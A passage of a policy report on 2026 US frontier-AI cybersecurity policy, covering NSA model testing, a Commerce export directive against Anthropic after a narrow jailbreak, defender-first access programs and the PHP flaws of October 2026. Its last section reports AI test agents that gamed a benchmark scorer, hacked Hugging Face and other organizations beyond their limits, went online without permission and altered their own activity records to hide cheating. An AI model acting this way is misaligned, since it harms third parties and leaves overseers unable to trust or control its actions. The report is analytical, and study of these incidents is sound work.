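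Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a license. It does not stop them from restricting a model under another law.

The president's main order on frontier models covers only one of the three dangers named in Biden's definition, and it never mentions biology. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it if the developer had signed a testing agreement. Officials still had biological risk in mind, since the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September lists biosecurity and chemical threats beside cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'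 Safety Accord*.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Section 3, June 2, 2026 | Directive to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, provisionally | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | The Fable and Mythos models |
| What must the developer do? | Report safety-test results | Nothing, but it may offer early access | Get a license before any foreign person has access |
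| Who decides? | Commerce Department | NSA director | Commerce Department |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes | No | No |

### What the agencies had finished by August

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was not classified, but the official said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

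Officials reviewed the finished text with companies, including Nvidia, on August 4, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to allies whose hospitals and banks run the same software.

More than a week after the deadline, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration had not identified the models likely to be covered or said when testing would begin. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing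 AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on September 10, and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

Several companies had seen the framework, so the agencies probably met the deadline for it. Outsiders could not tell whether the benchmark was ready or whether the NSA had designated any models.

### The directive to Anthropic

While the agencies were writing the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department used compulsion. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, was the same model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests related to hacking.

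On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export or transfer either model or to give any foreign person access, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

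The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the flaws. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

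If those tests are right, the incident showed no uplift over models already on the market. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behavior, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

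The government had some reason for caution. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, so its safeguards were the main barrier keeping the public from hacking abilities that Anthropic itself called "prodigious". Anthropic also thought someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Even a safeguard failure on a harmless task might lead a skilled attacker to something worse.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic ran the published comparisons and the government did not release its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, a task he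 said belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

### An untested use of export law

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown describes three ways in which this use was new:

- Commerce had previously tried to control model weights (a model's learned parameters), but never a model as such.
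- It treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not one. A bill before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the license requirement to foreigners from everywhere.

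An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown accepted that the risk of foreign military intelligence using such models had a factual basis, but questioned whether that risk justified a ban that would cover, for example, a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets.

### How the directive ended

On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either family of models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organizations.

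In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the company began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first two, if Anthropic's comparison is accurate.

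Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this extended nearly two years of existing work, and Anthropic had also advised officials as they developed the June 2 order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

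On June 26, OpenAI also limited a release, giving its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked for this limit on GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

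### Why hacking suited a deregulatory government

The administration had defended deregulation as a way to beat China. It could justify cyber testing on the same grounds, without appearing to abandon that race, because hacking was associated with foreign adversaries. By 2026, companies had publicly linked intrusions to Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups, whereas the most familiar biological scenario involved a novice or a terrorist cell.

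Cyber and biological threats differ more in how quickly AI models can be tested than in whether the government already had agencies and laws to address them. The NSA and CISA already worked on computer security, and section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud when attackers use AI. Making a biological weapon is also already a federal crime, and federal health and defense agencies work on that threat. But the NSA can run a model against software within a 30-day window, while the novices in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks on their laboratory tasks.

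The strongest attraction of cyber testing was probably that the same models can be used for defense. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital or a bank, so the administration could present early access as a service to industry. Much of the rest of the order concerns finding and patching flaws. AI also has defensive uses in biology, such as vaccine research, but advice that helps someone grow a virus does not immediately protect anyone from it. The order also aims to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", and an agency that spies on foreign networks has its own reasons to want early access to the best hacking models.

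Finally, the administration could test hacking ability without creating a license, which helps explain why it accepted cyber testing. This does not explain why it left biology out of the order, because testing for biology did not require a license either. CAISI's voluntary agreements already covered biology, and the Action Plan had proposed screening DNA orders without restricting AI companies.

All four conditions already existed in January 2025, yet the administration created no NSA review of frontier models for more than a year. The conditions may explain the kind of response it chose, but the timing depended on Mythos, which made the danger harder to dismiss. If Anthropic had withheld a model that spring because it could coach novices through growing a pathogen, the administration might well have ordered biological tests first.

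### Whether the directive contradicts this explanation

The June 12 directive imposed a license requirement, in the ordinary sense of the term, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming one. It is the fact hardest to reconcile with the view that the government preferred voluntary measures.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the administration objected more to general rules for developers than to using government power. A statute would have bound every company and required published criteria, whereas the letter affected one company, took effect at once and ended when Lutnick chose. Kessler showed the same preference in July, when he defended the directive but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules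 that apply equally to everyone.

An alternative explanation for the order's voluntary form is legal. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He saw no obvious basis in existing national security laws for making a company submit its model. If he is right, the order is voluntary as much because of the limits of presidential power as because of a dislike of regulation. The directive is consistent with his view, because restricting who may use a model is different from compelling a company to submit it for testing. But the threat of a restriction can persuade a company to submit its model anyway.

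The administration's relations with Anthropic offer another explanation. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's access was cut in late June, amid a dispute over Anthropic's role as a government supplier. Cutting off American intelligence staff would not obviously keep a model from foreign spies, so concern about hacking was probably not the only influence on policy toward the company. The request to OpenAI still suggests that the concern was real. The government ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI, which may reflect its relations with Anthropic or may simply be because Fable 5 was already public.

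The government gave the work to the NSA, although CAISI had more experience with commercial models. In the week Fable 5 came out, Gizmodo reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the White House had curbed CAISI amid concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the government had wanted only good measurement, it would have had little reason to weaken its main testing unit then. Moving the work to an intelligence agency kept the results secret and under the control of national security officials.

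By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) had described the arrangement as licensing in all but name. The best evidence for that description is Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera, who asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer could still legally release a model without showing it to the NSA, but it would know that Anthropic had lost its best product in an afternoon.

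## Giving defenders AI first, 2025 to 2026

A company whose new model is good at hacking can give it to people who protect software before anyone else. These defenders search their own programs and fix the flaws they find, so attackers who later get a similar model have less to exploit. This idea is behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's trusted-access programs and part of President Trump's June 2026 order. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had also built tools for defenders, but released them to everyone at the same time.

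Defenders soon found thousands of flaws. Fixing them took longer, and installing the fixes took longer still. The most public test came in October 2026, when governments took their own sites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported that by May 22, about six weeks after the program began, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

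These companies could fix their own code. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, and there the work slowed down. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos, with these results by the same date:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
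| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws sent to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

The 530 included some flaws nobody had checked, because a few maintainers preferred to get reports immediately. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before disclosure, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

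The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that an even lower share, 97 of 1,596, had been patched. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them, but that reason applies to fewer flaws as maintainers publish fixes.

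In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, which had to meet security requirements. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that they came from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as energy, water and health care. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's directive showed how easily foreign defenders could lose access.

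### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes different levels of access. Most approved defenders use GPT-5.5 through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Those whose authorized work requires more access can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, but they face stricter identity checks and monitoring. In a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and the ordinary model about 26%. That ability would also help criminals, so the program depends on checking who the users are.

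Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can also build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, so their customers benefit without using the model directly. This is probably the most realistic option for a small hospital that has no staff to run its own searches.

OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. Human experts check the model's findings, remove duplicates and help write patches, so maintainers don't have to sort through raw reports. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including curl and Python. A first five-day effort found hundreds of possible issues and led to dozens of accepted patches.

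OpenAI's largest figure is for Codex Security, a tool that searches customers' code. The company said its system had automatically judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed, and human reviewers had marked another 70,000 as fixed. It did not say how serious the findings were, so the total can't be compared with Anthropic's.

### The clearinghouse and patching by risk

Several companies searching the same software can each report the same flaw to its maintainer. Section 2(d) of the White House order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by July 2, 2026, with industry taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to divide up the searching, confirm which flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. But a shared list of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies, and some companies might hesitate to share flaws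 with an intelligence agency.

Section 2(c) gave CISA the same deadline to issue binding directives that would speed up and prioritize the defense of civilian federal systems. Prioritizing means that an agency first fixes the flaws that attackers are using or could use to do the most damage. CISA applied this principle to the PHP flaws when it added them to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26 and gave federal agencies until October 29 to act, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Three days is demanding for a large agency, but the deadline came eight days after the fix was available and did not bind hospitals or private companies.

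On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that the country still lacked "a coordinated national strategy" for using AI in cyber defense. In their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they asked the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force for a plan with agency responsibilities and measurable milestones. They did not mention the clearinghouse, so the letter does not show whether the agencies had set it up, but they were still asking for much of the coordination it was supposed to provide.

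### What a 30-day head start buys

Finding a serious flaw can now be cheap. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how a researcher used their own skill and $25 of GPT-5.6 Sol usage to find a way to take over WordPress sites. Other people published exploits within hours of the disclosure on July 17, according to Tenable's *wp2shell CVE-2026-63030 CVE-2026-60137 frequently asked questions about remote code execution* (2026).

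Suppose defenders get a powerful model 30 days before attackers do, and both would find the same flaw on the day they get it. The other figures are rough averages:

- Maintainers take 14 days to write a fix, Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos.
- Attackers take one day to write an exploit once they know of a flaw, rounded up from the 20-hour average that IAPS reported for April 2026.
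- After the fix comes out, an ordinary company takes 75 days to install it and a hospital takes 491. These come from the figures that the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, gave in 2025 (60 to 90 days for most industries).

Without a head start for defenders, attackers have an exploit on day 1 and the fix appears on day 14. With a head start, the fix still appears on day 14, but before attackers know about the flaw. They can then find it by comparing the old and new versions of the software, so they have an exploit on day 15.

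| Who installs the fix | Time to install | Days exposed, no head start | Days exposed, 30-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website with automatic updates | 1 day (assumed) | 14 | 0 |
| Ordinary company | 75 days | 88 | 74 |
| Hospital | 491 days | 504 | 490 |

Everyone gains 14 days, which protects the website completely but reduces the hospital's exposure by less than 3%. A longer head start would not help with this flaw, because the fix is ready on day 14 either way, but it would give maintainers time to fix others. If a fix takes more than 30 days to write, however, attackers can find the flaw before anyone can patch it.

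The 30 days in Trump's order, by contrast, come before trusted partners get the model, so a water company on the partner list would still be waiting for it during that time.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The security firm Calif found the two PHP flaws in August, using GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found them independently a few weeks later with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). An attacker could use either flaw to run code on a web server without a password.

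Both flaws are mistakes in how PHP handles memory. In one, according to the advisory in PHP's *News Archive* (2026), a request runs out of memory while PHP is still preparing its internal data, and PHP then cleans up the half-finished data as if it were valid. In the other, PHP keeps using data from an earlier request after releasing the memory that held it.

An audit in 2024 had already pointed to the first flaw, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). PHP's security team worked by consensus and feared that any fix might break other software. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. According to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), Wiz's researchers said the exploit required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could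 practically achieve" and that AI had made it much easier. AI therefore contributed mainly by showing that the flaw was dangerous.

Maintainers planned to release the fix on October 22 and had given some software distributors an early copy so that they could prepare. The secret came out before then. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), a Japanese summary of the PHP Foundation's account, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* give most of the sequence (times are in UTC):

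- **October 17.** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on a decoy server. It did not know how the attacker had learned of them.
- **October 20, about 15:00.** The flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. At 19:30 the PHP project warned the public and moved the release forward by a day.
- **October 20, about 20:00.** Calif accidentally published a video of the exploit. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
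- **October 21, about 02:00.** Amazon's decoy servers began to record more exploits.
- **October 21, 07:41.** Chainguard, a company that distributes secure software, released fixed versions more than six hours early, which let attackers study the fix before most users could install it.
- **October 21, 14:00.** The PHP project released the fix for everyone.

One of the people who leaked the news, a consultant, posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News. He later apologized and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and given the fix to the public as well as to customers.

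For about 23 hours, attackers had clues while most website owners had no fix. Turning a site off was the surest protection. The NSA told organizations to patch immediately or disconnect vulnerable systems, and the EU's cybersecurity response team gave similar advice. The French cybersecurity agency had local government sites taken down, including one for the Paris police. In the Netherlands, the national digital identity service and several hospital websites went offline, according to NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered*. Many of these shutdowns were precautions rather than signs of a break-in.

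Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the release and eventually millions. As of October 26, there were no public reports of a confirmed break-in at a real organization, according to SC World's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but had set up those servers to make the attack easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government. In November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government, though Palo Alto's retraction is a reason to be careful with such claims.

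Patching surged for two days and then slowed. After nearly a week, 11.2 million of the PHP services that reported their version had the fix and 32.5 million did not, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. After 29 days, more than half were still unpatched. These figures may overstate the danger because some Linux distributors fix PHP without changing its version number.

Many owners also had no official fix to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older received none, and Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that nearly 73% of installations ran versions that PHP no longer supported. Owners of those installations had to upgrade, which can break an old website, or rely on a third-party patch.

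The response to the WordPress flaw in July had gone better. WordPress forced automatic updates, and Wordfence wrote in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) that it expected most sites were no longer vulnerable, though there had been a large number of attacks. PHP's defenders had at least seven weeks between Calif's discovery and the fix, well over 30 days, but most of the servers that reported their version still weren't ready.

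### Does AI favor attack or defense?

The argument that AI favors attackers starts with how well hacking suits AI. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that each step of an intrusion produces an error message, a log or another result that a model can read and learn from. Defenders can use the same feedback to find flaws, but a model cannot decide when a hospital can manage with a scanner turned off. Every published fix also gives attackers a clue they can use against everyone who has not installed the fix.

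Old equipment makes this advantage last longer. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln told Information Age (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*) that PHP also runs on internal tools and network devices, and that he expected unmaintained systems to "be targets for a long time". Other developers catch up with each restricted model, so defenders cannot count on staying ahead.

The argument that AI favors defenders depends on its effects over several years. Developers can search their code before they release it, and one fix can protect every copy of a program. If the supply of serious flaws is limited, attackers should find it harder and harder to get in. Anthropic expects important software to become much more secure this way. Mythos found little in curl after other AI tools had already searched it, which offers some support for this view. Defenders also do not have to fix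 every flaw in time, because two-factor authentication, careful network settings and good logs can stop or expose an intruder who has found a way in.

Mozilla's experience doesn't yet show whether the supply of bugs is running out. The number of Firefox fixes each month jumped after the Mythos announcement, and Aldasoro and colleagues think it could either stay high or fall as the remaining bugs become rarer. PHP's maintainers announced another set of critical fixes in November, but these flaws affected only unusual configurations.

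Differences in how quickly systems are updated explain much of the disagreement over whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AI probably already helps defenders more in software that updates itself, such as browsers and WordPress, while it probably helps attackers more against old servers and hospital equipment, because finding flaws faster does little for owners who cannot install the fixes. The long-term case for defense is stronger than the short-term one, but it assumes that people eventually replace old systems.

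### Who is left out

Trump's order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". But access to a model is of little use to a water company that has no security staff. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University made this point in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), arguing that many of the most urgent fixes "have nothing to do with AI". They wrote that the government had cut CISA's resources and left AI companies to fill the gap, although companies can help with only part of the problem. Someone still has to check that a patch works on fragile equipment that must run all day.

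The people who write the fixes are short of help too. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. A week before the PHP emergency, Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, described a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and asked for money from companies that rely on PHP. OpenAI cites research on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of those studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

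Access also varies by country. By June, OpenAI had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and worked closely with the American and British governments. It named no government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Anthropic was still negotiating terms with the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Countries without access still benefit when others fix software they also use. A ministry in Kenya can install the PHP fix for free, as easily as one in France. But the ministry may also depend on a tax system or hospital database that a local company wrote, and nobody in Glasswing has a reason to search that code for flaws. Attackers with a downloadable model could search for them from outside, while the system's owners might have neither the best models nor the staff to use them.

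## AI agents under test attack real systems, July to November 2026

Until the summer of 2026, policy on AI-enabled hacking mostly concerned people who might use a model to attack, such as criminals and foreign spies. Then agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. The Trump administration responded with a voluntary accord and two task forces, and began to consider whether the law should require AI developers to report such incidents.

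### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

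On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few accounts on other companies' services and read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The breach was serious but far less harmful than the power cuts or hospital closures that governments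 feared.

OpenAI first said the models had been looking for the test's answers. At OpenAI's request, METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

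Hugging Face's staff also tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The attacking models had run with fewer restrictions than the commercial ones. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, but a smaller company might not have had the staff or computers to run its own model in the meantime.

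### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. In early August, Meta made a similar disclosure about one of its models.

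Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to a *New York Times* report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The applications were only a nuisance, but they show that a test can affect an organization that has no connection to it. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites.

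CNA, a news broadcaster, reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem.

### Why the incidents changed cyber policy

Earlier policy focused on who could use a model. Restricted releases and the early government access in Trump's June order are poorly suited to attacks that start inside the developer. The order's access period would not have covered the prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators were paying too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies deploy and contain their models.

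Testing also became a risk. Governments had encouraged tests in which a model with reduced safeguards attacks a target. These tests are safe only if the agents cannot reach real systems, so anyone who wants more testing also has to care about containment.

The state laws' condition that a model act without meaningful human supervision left out most criminal hacking, but it describes the conduct at Hugging Face fairly well. However, nobody has reported harm large enough to meet the laws' thresholds. In August, Alabama's attorney general nevertheless sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

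### Machine behavior or human error?

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. There is good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. Some agents altered records of their own activity to hide cheating from the scorer. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate, and the training system scored this as a success.

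The difficulty of the test made this behavior worse. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI had given the models far more computing time than its customers get. About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22%.

Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of the models as "rogue", which they think shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models did what people had told them to do, which was to find complicated paths through a computer system. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly emphasizes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Forlini's account and the Axios report on the warning signs give this sequence:

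| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorized message board, and others went online without permission | An internal team noticed |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious agent activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 8 to 13 | The agents prepared and carried out the attack | OpenAI did not know about the breach |
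| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | As a customer, it asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible |

Both readings are partly right. Woodward and Rogoyski are right about who was responsible, but "did what they had been instructed to do" goes too far, since nothing published suggests that OpenAI's staff told the models to attack another company or tamper with records. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the models, however, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it set limits. Neither reading requires malice, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

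The right remedy depends on the cause. If the main cause was a badly isolated test, developers can fix much of the problem with better isolation and a rule that staff stop a test when an alarm goes off. If training produced the behavior, a similar model might do the same thing while working for a customer who has given it access to real systems. Isolation would then help much less, because the customer needs the agent to have that access.

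### The September order and accord

On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, signed a voluntary accord with six of their companies and issued an executive order. The order had little to do with the incidents. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies the change to agencies' letters, websites and policy documents, but not to existing regulations or contracts.

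The accord addressed the summer's events more directly. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. It sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and gets problems fixed.
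3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and oversees repairs.

An outside auditor might have asked why OpenAI let its test continue after the June 27 alert. But the accord is not law, and it does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks. As Business Standard describes them, the four layers also don't require a company to tell the government or the victim about a breach. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

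### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

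The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, or until about February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement. Its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, covers biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transportation, water and emergency services. It also covers whether AI companies should have to notify the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the panel will suggest ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". These two aims may conflict, since a broad reporting duty might require a new law.

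Clayton was firmer than the accord about responsibility. On October 17, he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting and said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems.

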